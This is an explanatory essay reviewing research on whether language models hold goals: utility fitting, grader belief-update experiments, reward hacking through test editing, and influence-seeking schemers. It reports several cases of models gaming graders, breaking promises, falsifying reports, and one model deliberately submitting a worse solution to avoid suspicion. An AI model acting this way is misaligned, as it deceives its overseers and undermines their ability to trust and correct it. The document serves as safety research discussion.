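The researchers measured how far each model's utilities were from the best-fitting values of this kind, and this error fell substantially as models got larger. The error stayed high when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the method alone did not produce the good fit.

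This is probably the most direct evidence that language models rank some things according to what those things lead to. But the unrealistic probabilities can't show whether a model works out values from consequences, as the devaluation test can with rats. Such a model would fit even absurd probabilities if it believed them, but might not if it doubted them. A model that had merely absorbed from human writing that hard work is fairly good and success is very good could also fit only the realistic probabilities. To tell these apart, researchers would have to convince a model that a familiar means no longer worked, then see whether it rated the means lower.

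The test can't detect terminal goals either, because it assumes the reward is at the end states. A promotion at the end of one scenario might be worth having only for the salary. Savage's man who wanted a convertible for the sake of a holiday would pass the test, and so would a purely instrumental agent that valued the promotion for what came after it.

### What stated preferences can show

An answer of "A" or "B" shows only which option the model picks when asked. It might reflect what the model would try to bring about, or only its prediction of what a helpful assistant would answer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This links the models' choices between two options to their open answers,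 but neither kind of answer shows that a model would give something up to get what it prefers.

A model's choices across many questions can reveal preferences that a direct question would miss. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. The model wrote both the denial and the choices, so neither is automatically its true preference. But the mismatch shows that a model's description of its own values can differ from the pattern in its answers.

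The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. That would support the view that goals come from human writing, but developers also train most of their models to be similar assistants, which could have the same effect.

Two other findings bear on whether a model's goals are fixed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when the reversal was large. The researchers note that this doesn't show models actively resist such changes. The researchers also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum after some months. GPT-4o's choices fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, in which an extra month matters less the further away it is.

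An agent that discounts like this can change its mind just because time passes. For example, suppose it divides a sum due in t months by 1 + t. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, since the larger sum is worth only $750 to it. But it would prefer $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth about $107 and $77. A year later, it would switch to the $1,000. So a model that acts on preferences like these may have no consistent plan for the future, even if its preferences look coherent today.

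### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), comes closer to the kind of test psychologists use on rats. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents didn't show any AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour. The researchers couldn't tell the model directly what the grader wanted, because models often recognise such statements as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward.

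Early trials revealed another problem. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model might do what the grader wants only because it assumes that users want the same. The final method therefore set the grader against somebody else:

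1. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader preferred one thing and that users, for example, preferred the opposite.
2. A second copy learned the reverse.
3. The researchers gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often they did the thing in question.

If the copies differ in the direction the grader prefers, the model is favouring the grader. The researchers tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

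They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones on trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against EU law, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

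A more serious test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time after reading the reverse. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The difference was also much larger for the late version in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

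| Model | Behaviour | Change when the grader's supposed preference was reversed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in training | Breaking a promise | 16 |
| o3, late in training | Breaking a promise | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Style of code | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after learning to cheat on tests | Style of code | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Style of code | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, after learning to cheat on tests | Style of code | 15 |

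In the late version of o3, keeping a promise seems to have been largely a means to approval. The model could not have learned by practice that lying now brought approval, so it must have combined its new belief about the grader with something it already wanted, or was at least disposed to pursue. In one transcript it described what it was about to do as "explicit deception" and did it anyway.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases this tendency comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method many times before it gave reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret.

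### Cheating that spreads to new tasks

The last four rows of the table concern *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks graded by tests, and both learned to edit the tests. After this training, the grader's supposed taste in code also influenced them more. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of tampering with tests wouldn't explain the change.

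Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained the same two open models on a varied set of tasks that allowed cheating. The models then cheated in new settings with a different structure, and the trained GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on two sets of standard programming problems. They cheated less on the harder set, probably because cheating was harder there too. In training, cheating began around the time the models stopped improving at the real task or started getting worse at it.

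It is less clear whether cheating on tests makes a model behave badly in other ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that it did, but Yudelson and Ivanov found no egregious misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models, found some. Models misbehaved more when they reasoned openly about the hack than when they learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly.

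One explanation is that training strengthens the reasoning that led to an action as well as the action itself. A model that cheats while thinking of itself as a cheat might then behave more like one in other situations. This would fit both Turner's account of what reward does and the idea that models take their goals from characters in human writing. But the two groups of models differed in other ways, and their written reasoning may not have produced their behaviour.

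### Approval as an end or a means

None of these experiments shows that a model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say they deliberately defined reward-seeking to cover both a model that treats approval as an end and one that wants approval so that nobody modifies it. Either model would do what it believed the grader rewarded.

A model that wanted approval only to protect some other goal would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect that goal, whereas a model that wanted approval for its own sake should still try to please it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a related experiment, sometimes called an "honest test", in which developers make a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward on the current task should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while a model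 that wants to keep its influence should refuse and go on looking harmless.

Mallen and Shlegeris call a model of the latter kind an influence-seeker if influence is all it ultimately wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also find similar motives such as this plausible. An influence-seeker by definition wants influence as an end, though it looks a little like the purely instrumental investor because it uses whatever influence it has to secure more. Selection explains only how it could have come to want influence that way.

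A model's instrumental goal might also become a terminal one. A schemer that seeks reward for the sake of paperclips may never need to do anything in training except get reward. Whatever made it care about paperclips would then go unused and might disappear, leaving a model that wants reward for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris call this "the instrumental becomes the terminal". Allport described the same change in the sailor, but the cause here is different. Training may remove the old goal because keeping it takes up room in the network. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a language model.

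A model's written reasoning doesn't settle what its goals rest on. A sentence such as "this will get a higher reward" may mean only that the work will be better, or may echo what people have written about AI. Anthropic found that one of its models, Claude Mythos, had obtained the correct answers to a problem and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have been protecting its eventual score, or avoiding discovery for some other reason.

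Mazeika and colleagues trained *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict how much the model would prefer each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' answers. So information about the model's preferences is present in the network before it answers, but a probe alone can't show that the model uses that information to choose.

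Researchers can test that by altering the activity and observing what changes. Højmark and colleagues describe such work at Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it received less reward, which shows that the representation helped produce the behaviour.

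*From personas to intentions* suggests combining evidence from a model's internals with its behaviour and its own explanations to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows. Even a good reconstruction might list "please the grader" without showing why the model wants to please the grader. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes approval leads to, without changing the approval itself.
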